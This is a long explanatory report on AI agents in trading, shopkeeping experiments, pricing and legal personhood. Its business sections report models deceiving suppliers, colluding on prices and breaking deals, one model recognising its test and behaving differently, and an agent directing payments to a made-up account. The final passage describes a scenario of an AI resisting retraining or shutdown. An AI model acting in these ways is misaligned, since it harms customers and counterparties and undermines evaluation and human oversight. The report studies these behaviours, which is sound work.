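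Regulators have mostly been gathering views. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, promised a "grounded" approach and invited industry comments. On 9 November the SEC held a roundtable on machine-readable data and "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. Alois (2026) reports in *SEC And AI* that the programme covered how market participants use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it. Newsroom America's *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins* (2026) describes speeches by Atkins and Commissioner Mark Uyeda but mentions no new rule.

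### What financial firms let agents do

Professional firms have so far given agents less freedom to trade than some of Robinhood's customers have. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, finds that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk operational tasks. Fully autonomous trading is not among the main uses. The report attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what an AI system will produce, and of testing and limiting one while market conditions keep changing.

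US brokers show a similar pattern. FINRA found that their most common use of generative AI was summarising documents and extracting information from them. Ruppert writes that the types of agent firms are beginning to explore include trade execution agents, which devise strategies and place orders.

The much-repeated figure that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI doesn't measure how much trading agents do. It comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported by Seers (2026). The survey figure is a share of firms, so a bank whose agent sorts customer emails counts as much as a fund whose agent buys shares. The answers also depend on what each firm takes "agentic" to mean, and vendors apply the word to a lot of ordinary automation.

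The Bank of England expects firms' caution to fade if AI systems start to beat older models in tests. Firms might then rely directly on the AI systems for trading and portfolio decisions. The Bank's main worry about this is that many systems could act alike.

### How similar agents could deepen a fall

A price fall can deepen when each drop gives someone else a reason to sell. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers.

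Take an invented share that trades at $100, and assume that every 10,000 shares sold in a short time push the price down by $1. A large investor sells after some bad news, and two groups of agents react:

| What happens | Shares sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The investor sells | 20,000 | $98 |
| 100 agents take the 2% fall as a warning, and each sells 300 shares | 30,000 | $95 |
| 50 agents reach automatic exits set at $95, and each sells 400 shares | 20,000 | $93 |

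The news alone moved the price by $2, and the agents added another $5, though none of them malfunctioned. Selling early may have been sensible for each owner, since those who sold at $97 did better than those who sold at $94. Automatic exits would have reduced losses for the agents on the DXAP platform, but they make a fall worse when many owners set them at the same level.

In a real market the price would not move so evenly. It might move less, because investors who think the share is worth $100 would be glad to buy at $95, or more, because firms that are normally ready to buy tend to withdraw during unusual price movements, as they did in 2010.

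Agents built on different models could also react alike because they learned from similar data, read the same news service or see the same list of the day's biggest fallers. The agents on DXAP favoured whatever appeared on their leaderboard, so a popular data display could lead agents from several companies to trade alike. Their owners could not easily notice, since each sees only one agent.

### Why it may not happen

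Suppose the first 100 agents in the example had mixed instructions. At $98, 40 of them sell 300 shares each, 30 buy 300 each and 30 do nothing. Net sales are 3,000 shares, so the price falls by another 30 cents, to $97.70. Because it never reaches $95, the automatic exits are not triggered.

There is some evidence that instructions can separate agents in this way. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2024) describes a simulated stock market in which language models with different strategies, information and starting wealth traded through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell like the one on a real exchange. The models kept consistently to the strategies they were given. That is reassuring if owners want different things, but the same consistency would make agents trade together if thousands of owners asked for the same popular strategy.

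Agents also make different choices by chance. Even the most consistent model in the DXAP researchers' repeated tests often changed its choice. These random differences weaken herding, but it can still happen, as the token rush showed.

Agents also control little money so far. The $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts could hardly move the US stock market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars. But it could move a small company's share price if enough agents chose that stock.

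Trading halts would also interrupt the selling in the example. A drop from $100 to $95 within a few minutes would reach the edge of a large company's price band, and trading would probably pause before all the automatic exits had gone through. Other investors would then have five minutes to decide whether the share was cheap. The pause in 2010 lasted only five seconds, and it worked because buyers came back. Pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US markets had almost 1,300 of them, many in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value the funds while some of the shares inside them weren't trading. A pause also doesn't change the agents' instructions, so the agents may resume selling when the market reopens.

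For these reasons, AI agents seem unlikely to be the main cause of a market crash at their present scale. The risk would grow if large trading firms gave similar systems direct control of their portfolios. Existing trading halts would then slow a fall more reliably than they would limit its size.

### The Bank of England's plans

The Bank of England has examined this risk in more public detail than the US regulators. In January a parliamentary committee accused it and other authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected the charge on 1 April in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She said that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such threats, had asked for more work on agents in payments and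 markets.

Much of this work on markets uses simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market while researchers observe them. The project was still under way in June. An outline of the plan, also called *Project Logos*, includes a comparison with agents that follow simple fixed rules. Ordinary programs and people can herd too, so the comparison is needed to show whether language models make herding worse. The researchers also want to learn what makes agents act alike, how far they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

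Some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden mentions in another context, so agents that trade steadily with pretend money in a simulation might not do so in a real crisis. The project could still identify designs that herd even in simulations, and that herding would be a good reason to keep them out of real markets.

One intervention under study is to build public goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent might sell more slowly when the whole market is falling. But its owner would usually prefer it to sell before everyone else does. If only some agents held back, their owners would lose money to the others, so this approach probably needs a rule that binds all agents.

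Breeden also raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The speech lists them among the things that simulations could explore, which is more tentative than Seers's description of them as measures under consideration. Existing halts already stop all trading when prices fall far enough. A kill switch might act earlier, on signs that AI systems were failing, or stop only the agents. Either version could backfire, because if some agents were buying while others sold, switching them all off would remove buyers when the market needed them.

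In payments, the Bank is more concerned with consent and errors. Breeden noted that shoppers mostly let agents recommend products but still make the payment themselves, and that technology and payment companies are working to automate the payment too. The *Financial Stability Report* cites the International Monetary Fund's concern that an AI system may respond differently to the same request on different days, while a payment system has to produce a clear and legally certain result every time. The Bank is studying how a customer can authorise a series of purchases in advance, who is liable for a mistaken purchase, and where the money comes from when a payment has to be reversed.

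Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, although requiring a person to approve everything would settle some of these questions. If she is right, oversight will have to rely more on limits that software enforces and records that investigators can check afterwards.

### Telling agents' trades apart

Using a switch to stop only AI agents, or investigating whether they had caused a crash, would require a way to recognise them. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 crash, partly because no single record covered the whole market. The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule that created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options.

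That database may soon have a new owner. In April the SEC asked for comments on the database's future in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that on 20 November the agency proposed to rescind the rule behind the database. The records would continue, but the SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it in place of the industry, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

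Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that investigators could tell which order came first. That is precise enough for today's AI agents, many of which make a decision every few minutes. But the requirement would not show which orders came from agents, and Legis1 reports that firms would send the SEC substantially the same trade data as before.

Robinhood's separate agent accounts partly solve the problem, because the broker knows which accounts agents use and could tell a regulator. But separate accounts wouldn't reveal an agent that logs in as its owner and trades through an ordinary website. The database also leaves out cryptocurrency. The SEC is taking comments on the proposal until 25 January 2027, so anyone who wants agents' orders to be labelled can ask for that.

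## What happens when an AI agent makes business decisions?

AI agents have hired staff, obtained permits, found suppliers and set prices for real shops, but most of the shops have lost money. In experiments, pricing agents kept prices high without being told to collude, which is hard to address under competition law. At least one large investor uses AI to recommend how to vote its clients' shares, but people make the final decision.

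### Claude's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge and posed as the agent's wholesaler.

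Claudius worked at step three of the scale in the first section, because nobody approved its prices or discounts. It quickly found suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful substances, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and a large purchase of metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

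Employees easily talked Claudius into discounts. A 25% discount on an item that costs $8 and sells for $10 turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

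Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the project's second phase, with newer models and tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money from customers before ordering. Anthropic gave it no means of paying suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Its spending was therefore at step two, while its prices and dealings with customers stayed at step three.

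Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting a customer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

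The agents made some legal mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters run the experiment in their newsroom, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000, and its agents ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The agents did better in Anthropic's own offices, where they made a profit, but staff still had to rescue them from bad deals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits would cover that help or the cost of running the models.

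### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs had already tested AI models as shopkeepers in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule.

The current version gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays daily fees, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the public leaderboard, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages in September:

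| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,000 |

All these models multiplied their money while acting at step three, within the rules of the simulation. The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best score, though the estimate doesn't seem to be based on a person taking the test. Small gaps in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5 is about $2,100 either way, much more than its lead over Opus 4.7.

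Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The suspicion was partly justified, because the simulation includes dishonest suppliers and suppliers that fail. But if a model's score depends on whether it believes the shop is real, the score is a poor guide to how the model would run a real shop.

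An agent that earns a high balance may also have behaved in ways that would get a real business into trouble. In the September tests, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, and the owner would bear the consequences.

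### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs moved on to real premises in April 2026 with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop it leased for three years. It gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months.

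After five months the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the rest would last about seven and a half months, although early spending probably included some one-off costs. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. He had to order a drink called Olipop from Luna over a telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

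Accounts of Luna's independence differ. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna itself wrote, gives examples of stock orders and schedule changes that nobody approved beforehand. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, but both accounts could be partly right if Luna handled routine orders at step three and larger decisions at step two.

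The dismissal of an employee in August was at step two. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer (Fortune, 2026), so it would presumably have had to answer for an unfair dismissal.

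The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and orders stock at step three, while people make the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

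By May the café had sold about $5,700 of goods and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. That is more plausible than Landymore's explanation, needless supplies, because gloves and napkins are cheap. Setup costs can't explain the café's results in November, though. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that it made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days running the model cost as much as the café's revenue or more.

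Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's repeat orders to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take it into account. That may explain the glove orders, but a larger window might not prevent other failures. In the original simulation, Petersson's study found no clear link between breakdowns and when the window filled up.

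### Why good work on separate tasks may not produce a profit

The strongest evidence that agents can manage a business comes from limited tasks with a clear result, such as getting a permit or finding a supplier. Profit depends on many such tasks and on decisions whose effects take weeks to appear. Mona could open an account with a bakery, but to make a profit it also had to order the right amount of bread every day and attract enough customers to buy it.

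People also do more of the work than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Carson still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

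Andon Labs removed this help in its newest experiment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents chose what to sell, but Andon Labs set the budget and the rules, so the agents were still at step three.

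All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. It made no sales, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Most new businesses run by people would also fail to make a profit in just over three days, so the experiment is a better test of whether agents can set up a business than of whether they can sustain one.

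The claim that agents can already manage firms therefore holds for much of a manager's daily work, if people are available to correct mistakes, but not yet for running a whole business at a profit over months. Anthropic's office shop came closest in its second phase, with captive customers and a good deal of human help. None of the real shops was compared with a similar one run by a person, who might also have lost money selling board games and soap dispensers in the same spot. A fairer test would give a person and an agent similar shops for a year and charge each for all the labour and computing they used.

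### How two sellers can keep prices high without talking

An agent that sets prices well for its owner can still harm customers. Take two invented online shops, A and B, that sell similar bags of coffee. Each bag costs the shop $10, and ordinary competition would bring the price down to $14. The weekly profits might look like this:

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $14 and sell 100 bags each | $400 | $400 |
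| Both charge $18 and sell 80 bags each | $640 | $640 |
| A charges $16 and sells 130 bags, B charges $18 and sells 35 | $780 | $280 |

If both shops charge $18, A can gain $140 in a week by cutting its price to $16. But if B's agent responds by dropping to $14 and A has to follow, A earns $400 a week instead of $640, and by the end of the second week it is worse off than if it had left its price alone. An agent that learns to expect this response has a reason to keep charging $18, even if it has never exchanged a message with the other shop, and customers then pay $4 more per bag than they would at $14.

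The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would collude on prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In their main experiment, two agents built on GPT-4 sold competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each round, they set prices at the same time, after seeing past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written in earlier rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and nothing in the instructions told them to collude.

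In the standard version of this market, each unit costs the seller $1. Sellers who compete fully charge about $1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about $1.92, or 31% more. The agents settled above the competitive price, by an amount that depended on harmless-looking wording in their instructions. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The researchers also found that concern in the agents' notes about starting a price war helped keep prices up.

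The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in real shops, because two copies of one model in a simple market are more likely to coordinate prices than a dozen different sellers with changing costs. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones have colluded more openly when they could communicate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version of Vending-Bench where agents run competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

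The tendency to collude varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and in the company's other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The three models Andon Labs tested in September deceived their suppliers but didn't collude with one another. All these agents set prices at step three, and an owner who looked only at profits might mistake the collusion for good management.

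### When pricing software breaks the law

US law bans competitors from agreeing to fix prices, even if they later break the agreement. If two companies' agents made the deal that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, the companies probably could not defend themselves by showing that both had undercut the agreed price. But a court would still have to decide whether an exchange between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners, especially if neither owner knew about it.

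Competition law is harder to apply to the GPT-4 agents' behaviour. Competitors may lawfully watch each other's prices and respond to them, so high prices alone don't prove an agreement. If shops A and B each chose a pricing agent independently and the agents learned to avoid a price war, the shops might not have broken any law.

Regulators have more grounds to act when several competitors use the same software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' private data to recommend current rents and could train its software on such data only if it was at least a year old. But sharing a software supplier isn't necessarily illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas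 hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences didn't restrain competition between the hotels.

California and New York have since passed laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs don't have to begin by ruling out the possibility that the sellers acted independently. New York's law, which applies only to housing, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data.

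California's definition of a common pricing method doesn't require the competitors' data to be private, so two coffee shops might meet it if their agents run on the same AI model and read each other's public prices. But they would break the law only if there was also an agreement or coercion.

### Who decides how to vote the shares?

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on matters such as executive pay and mergers. Most savers who own shares through a fund leave these votes to the fund's manager. Fund managers have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals at each company's meeting and recommend how to vote.

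In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business was dropping outside proxy advisers for its US votes. It would instead use its own AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers. The managers still decide how to vote, so the system is at step one of the scale, or step two if it also fills in the ballot. The firm remains legally responsible, because US rules require investment advisers to vote in their clients' best interest.

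The number of shares involved is hard to establish. JPMorgan's asset managers oversee more than $7 trillion, but that total includes bonds, cash and foreign shares, so the holdings Proxy IQ advises on are worth far less.

The reports describe how JPMorgan would use the system rather than how well it has worked, and they mention no failures. The most likely failure is a mistake that nobody catches. If each of the 3,000 meetings had ten questions, the managers would face 30,000 decisions, most of them during a few months in spring. Twenty people working for 60 days would each have to make 25 decisions a day on top of their other work, and would probably accept most recommendations without reading the underlying documents.

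A fund manager could also move to step three without much new technology. Some investors already have their votes cast automatically as a proxy adviser recommends, unless someone changes them before the deadline. This is called robovoting. If an AI system took the adviser's place, software could vote on who sits on a company's board, even though the law allows only people to hold the seats.

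## Can an AI system own property, sign contracts or sit on a board?

An AI system has no legal personhood today, so any property, debts or contracts it takes on belong to a person or organisation. One US law professor argues that existing company law offers a way round this. Delaware and Argentina are considering new kinds of company for AI agents to run, but several US states have banned AI personhood. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund lists an AI system on its board, but it is doubtful that the system's vote has legal force.

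### Who owns what an agent buys

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Human beings are natural persons, while companies, charities and governments are juridical persons, with legal rights and duties of their own. Nearly all juridical persons are groups of people acting together, but a few countries have extended the status to rivers, with human guardians to act for them. A state could probably extend it to AI systems too.

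For now, the law treats software as a thing that people own and use. If Ana's AI agent orders a laptop, the shop's contract is with Ana, who owns the laptop and owes the price. The AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because US agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, according to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to pay for the damage herself, but software has nothing to pay with, so the loss falls on its user, its developer or the other party.

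### Contracts that nobody read

US law settled around 2000 that programs can form contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, this is true even if no person knew about or reviewed what the program did. A federal law of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So Ana can't escape the laptop order just by showing that she never saw it. The state law gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 10 instead of 1, if the software gave no chance to correct it. It is much less clear that this protection covers a mistake by the person's own agent.

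Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sell ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's argument that a mistake about the price made the contracts void. The judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew to decide whether the firm had knowingly taken advantage of an error. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because the developer didn't write the model's individual decisions and the user may have typed only one sentence.

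A company that deploys software also can't easily avoid responsibility for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that argument.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, accepts that software isn't a legal person but argues that it can have the use of one. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form of business. An LLC is a juridical person, its owners are its members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets most of its rules. Bayern's method has four steps:

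1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers assets to the company, which may include the program itself.
4. She withdraws, and the operating agreement provides that the company will continue without any members.

The second step is the most important. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of a program. For example, the agreement might provide that the company accepts an offer whenever the program outputs "yes". The company can then buy a house or file a lawsuit based on the program's decision. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, calls the result basic legal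 personhood or "a very close surrogate of it".

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these laws as default rules that an operating agreement can change. Where a state requires a member, the founder might set up two companies that own each other. But a judge could decide that legislators never meant to allow a company with nobody behind it. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) responds to the prediction that courts would find some way to block the arrangement, because it is too unfamiliar or because they fear robots taking over. Bayern doesn't think such objections defeat his reading of the statutes. No US court appears to have ruled on the question.

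Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks agentic AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" built into the process. Her objection doesn't apply to Bayern's method, because it has a human founder. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern adds that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies because organisers can choose among many jurisdictions and legal structures.

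In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the law professor Lynn LoPucki wrote that Bayern had shown that anyone can confer legal personhood on an algorithm "merely by putting it in control" of an LLC. That is too strong while the LLC still has a member, who can usually rewrite the operating agreement or close the company. Software can run the LLC just as fully while it has a member, but the member's withdrawal removes the owner who could overrule the software.

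A memberless company would also have trouble opening a bank account, because US banks generally must first identify at least one person who controls the company.

### States that have banned AI personhood

Idaho passed the first US ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Legal Personhood of Potential People* traces the Idaho and Utah laws to a belief that granting personhood to anything non-human would dilute the rights of humans. One Idaho sponsor said she didn't want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences".

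Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects. It doesn't mention what a business may let software decide. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, so a Utah court would have to decide whether recognising the company as a legal person amounts to recognising the program as one.

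Legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws:

- **Tennessee:** Both chambers passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The governor had until about 8 May to veto it. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.
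- **Oklahoma:** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.
- **Missouri:** Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* has a list of excluded things much like Utah's.
- **Ohio:** Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient.
- **Kentucky:** A state representative announced a bill in September 2026 that would stop anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, as reported by James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

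*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four states had bans by November, so one more had probably joined the original three. Tennessee's wording would exclude AI from the definition of a natural person, but companies aren't natural persons either, so the state could still create a new kind of company for AI to run.

*Open letter to Ohio House reps* objects that the Ohio bill would make AI agents impossible to sue. But a victim couldn't collect damages from an agent that owns nothing. She would do better to sue the people and companies responsible for it, if the law allows it.

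### Delaware's AI company and Argentina's non-human corporation

A state committee in Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, has drafted a law for a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Under the 2 June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The company could sue, be sued and do whatever its stated purpose required, except banking.

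The draft rules out Bayern's method. An AIC must have exactly one member, which can't be another AIC, and it dissolves if it has none. The member receives the profits and can dissolve the company at any time. The agent would therefore be at step three of the scale in the first section, acting alone within limits set by others. The company rather than the agent would own the property.

The member would get a liability shield in return for putting up capital. Suppose the state sets the minimum at $100,000, the company holds that much beyond its debts, and its agent then causes $1 million of damage. The victim can take what the company has, but the member doesn't have to cover the other $900,000 if the capital was sufficient for that kind of business. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or knowingly let it act outside its stated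 purpose. The draft also presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a victim wouldn't have to prove a program's intent.

AICs would exist only in a 30-month trial, and a committee would have to approve each application. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main public case for them in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. They argue that a ban would drive autonomous businesses offshore, whereas a legal form gives victims "a defined target" for claims. Both have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads industry's part in it, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would bring in fees (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

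Delaware legislators won't consider the bill before 2027. In October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026). The plan was still a proposal on 19 November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described how it would work.

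In May, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bolder plan for a "non-human corporation". Human shareholders would be optional, which brings it closer to Bayern's company with no members. But according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, it would also need a human compliance officer.

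### Would personhood make anyone safer?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised the Argentine plan for leaving no human accountable, which he said company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied that regulators can deal more easily with a named legal entity than with unaccountable software. But prosecution deters executives because they can go to prison, and an AI system faces no comparable punishment.

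Whether a separate legal entity helps victims depends largely on how much money it holds. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, notes Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner with $2 million could split a business into 20 entities with $100,000 each. If one of them did $1.5 million of damage, its victims would recover at most $100,000, although the undivided business could have paid in full. Insurance might not solve this, because entities that run on the same model could all fail at once, and the model's developer bears only a small part of the cost under current rules. Delaware's committee could refuse such an arrangement during the trial, but the problem would be harder to control if anyone could create an AIC by filing a form.

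Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) makes a different argument, about AI systems that might resist human control. In their scenario, a capable AI system has goals that its developer didn't intend, so the developer would want to retrain it or shut it down. The system would then have a reason to resist, and the developer, expecting this, would have a reason to act first. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A promise of good treatment alone doesn't help, because neither side can trust the other to keep it.

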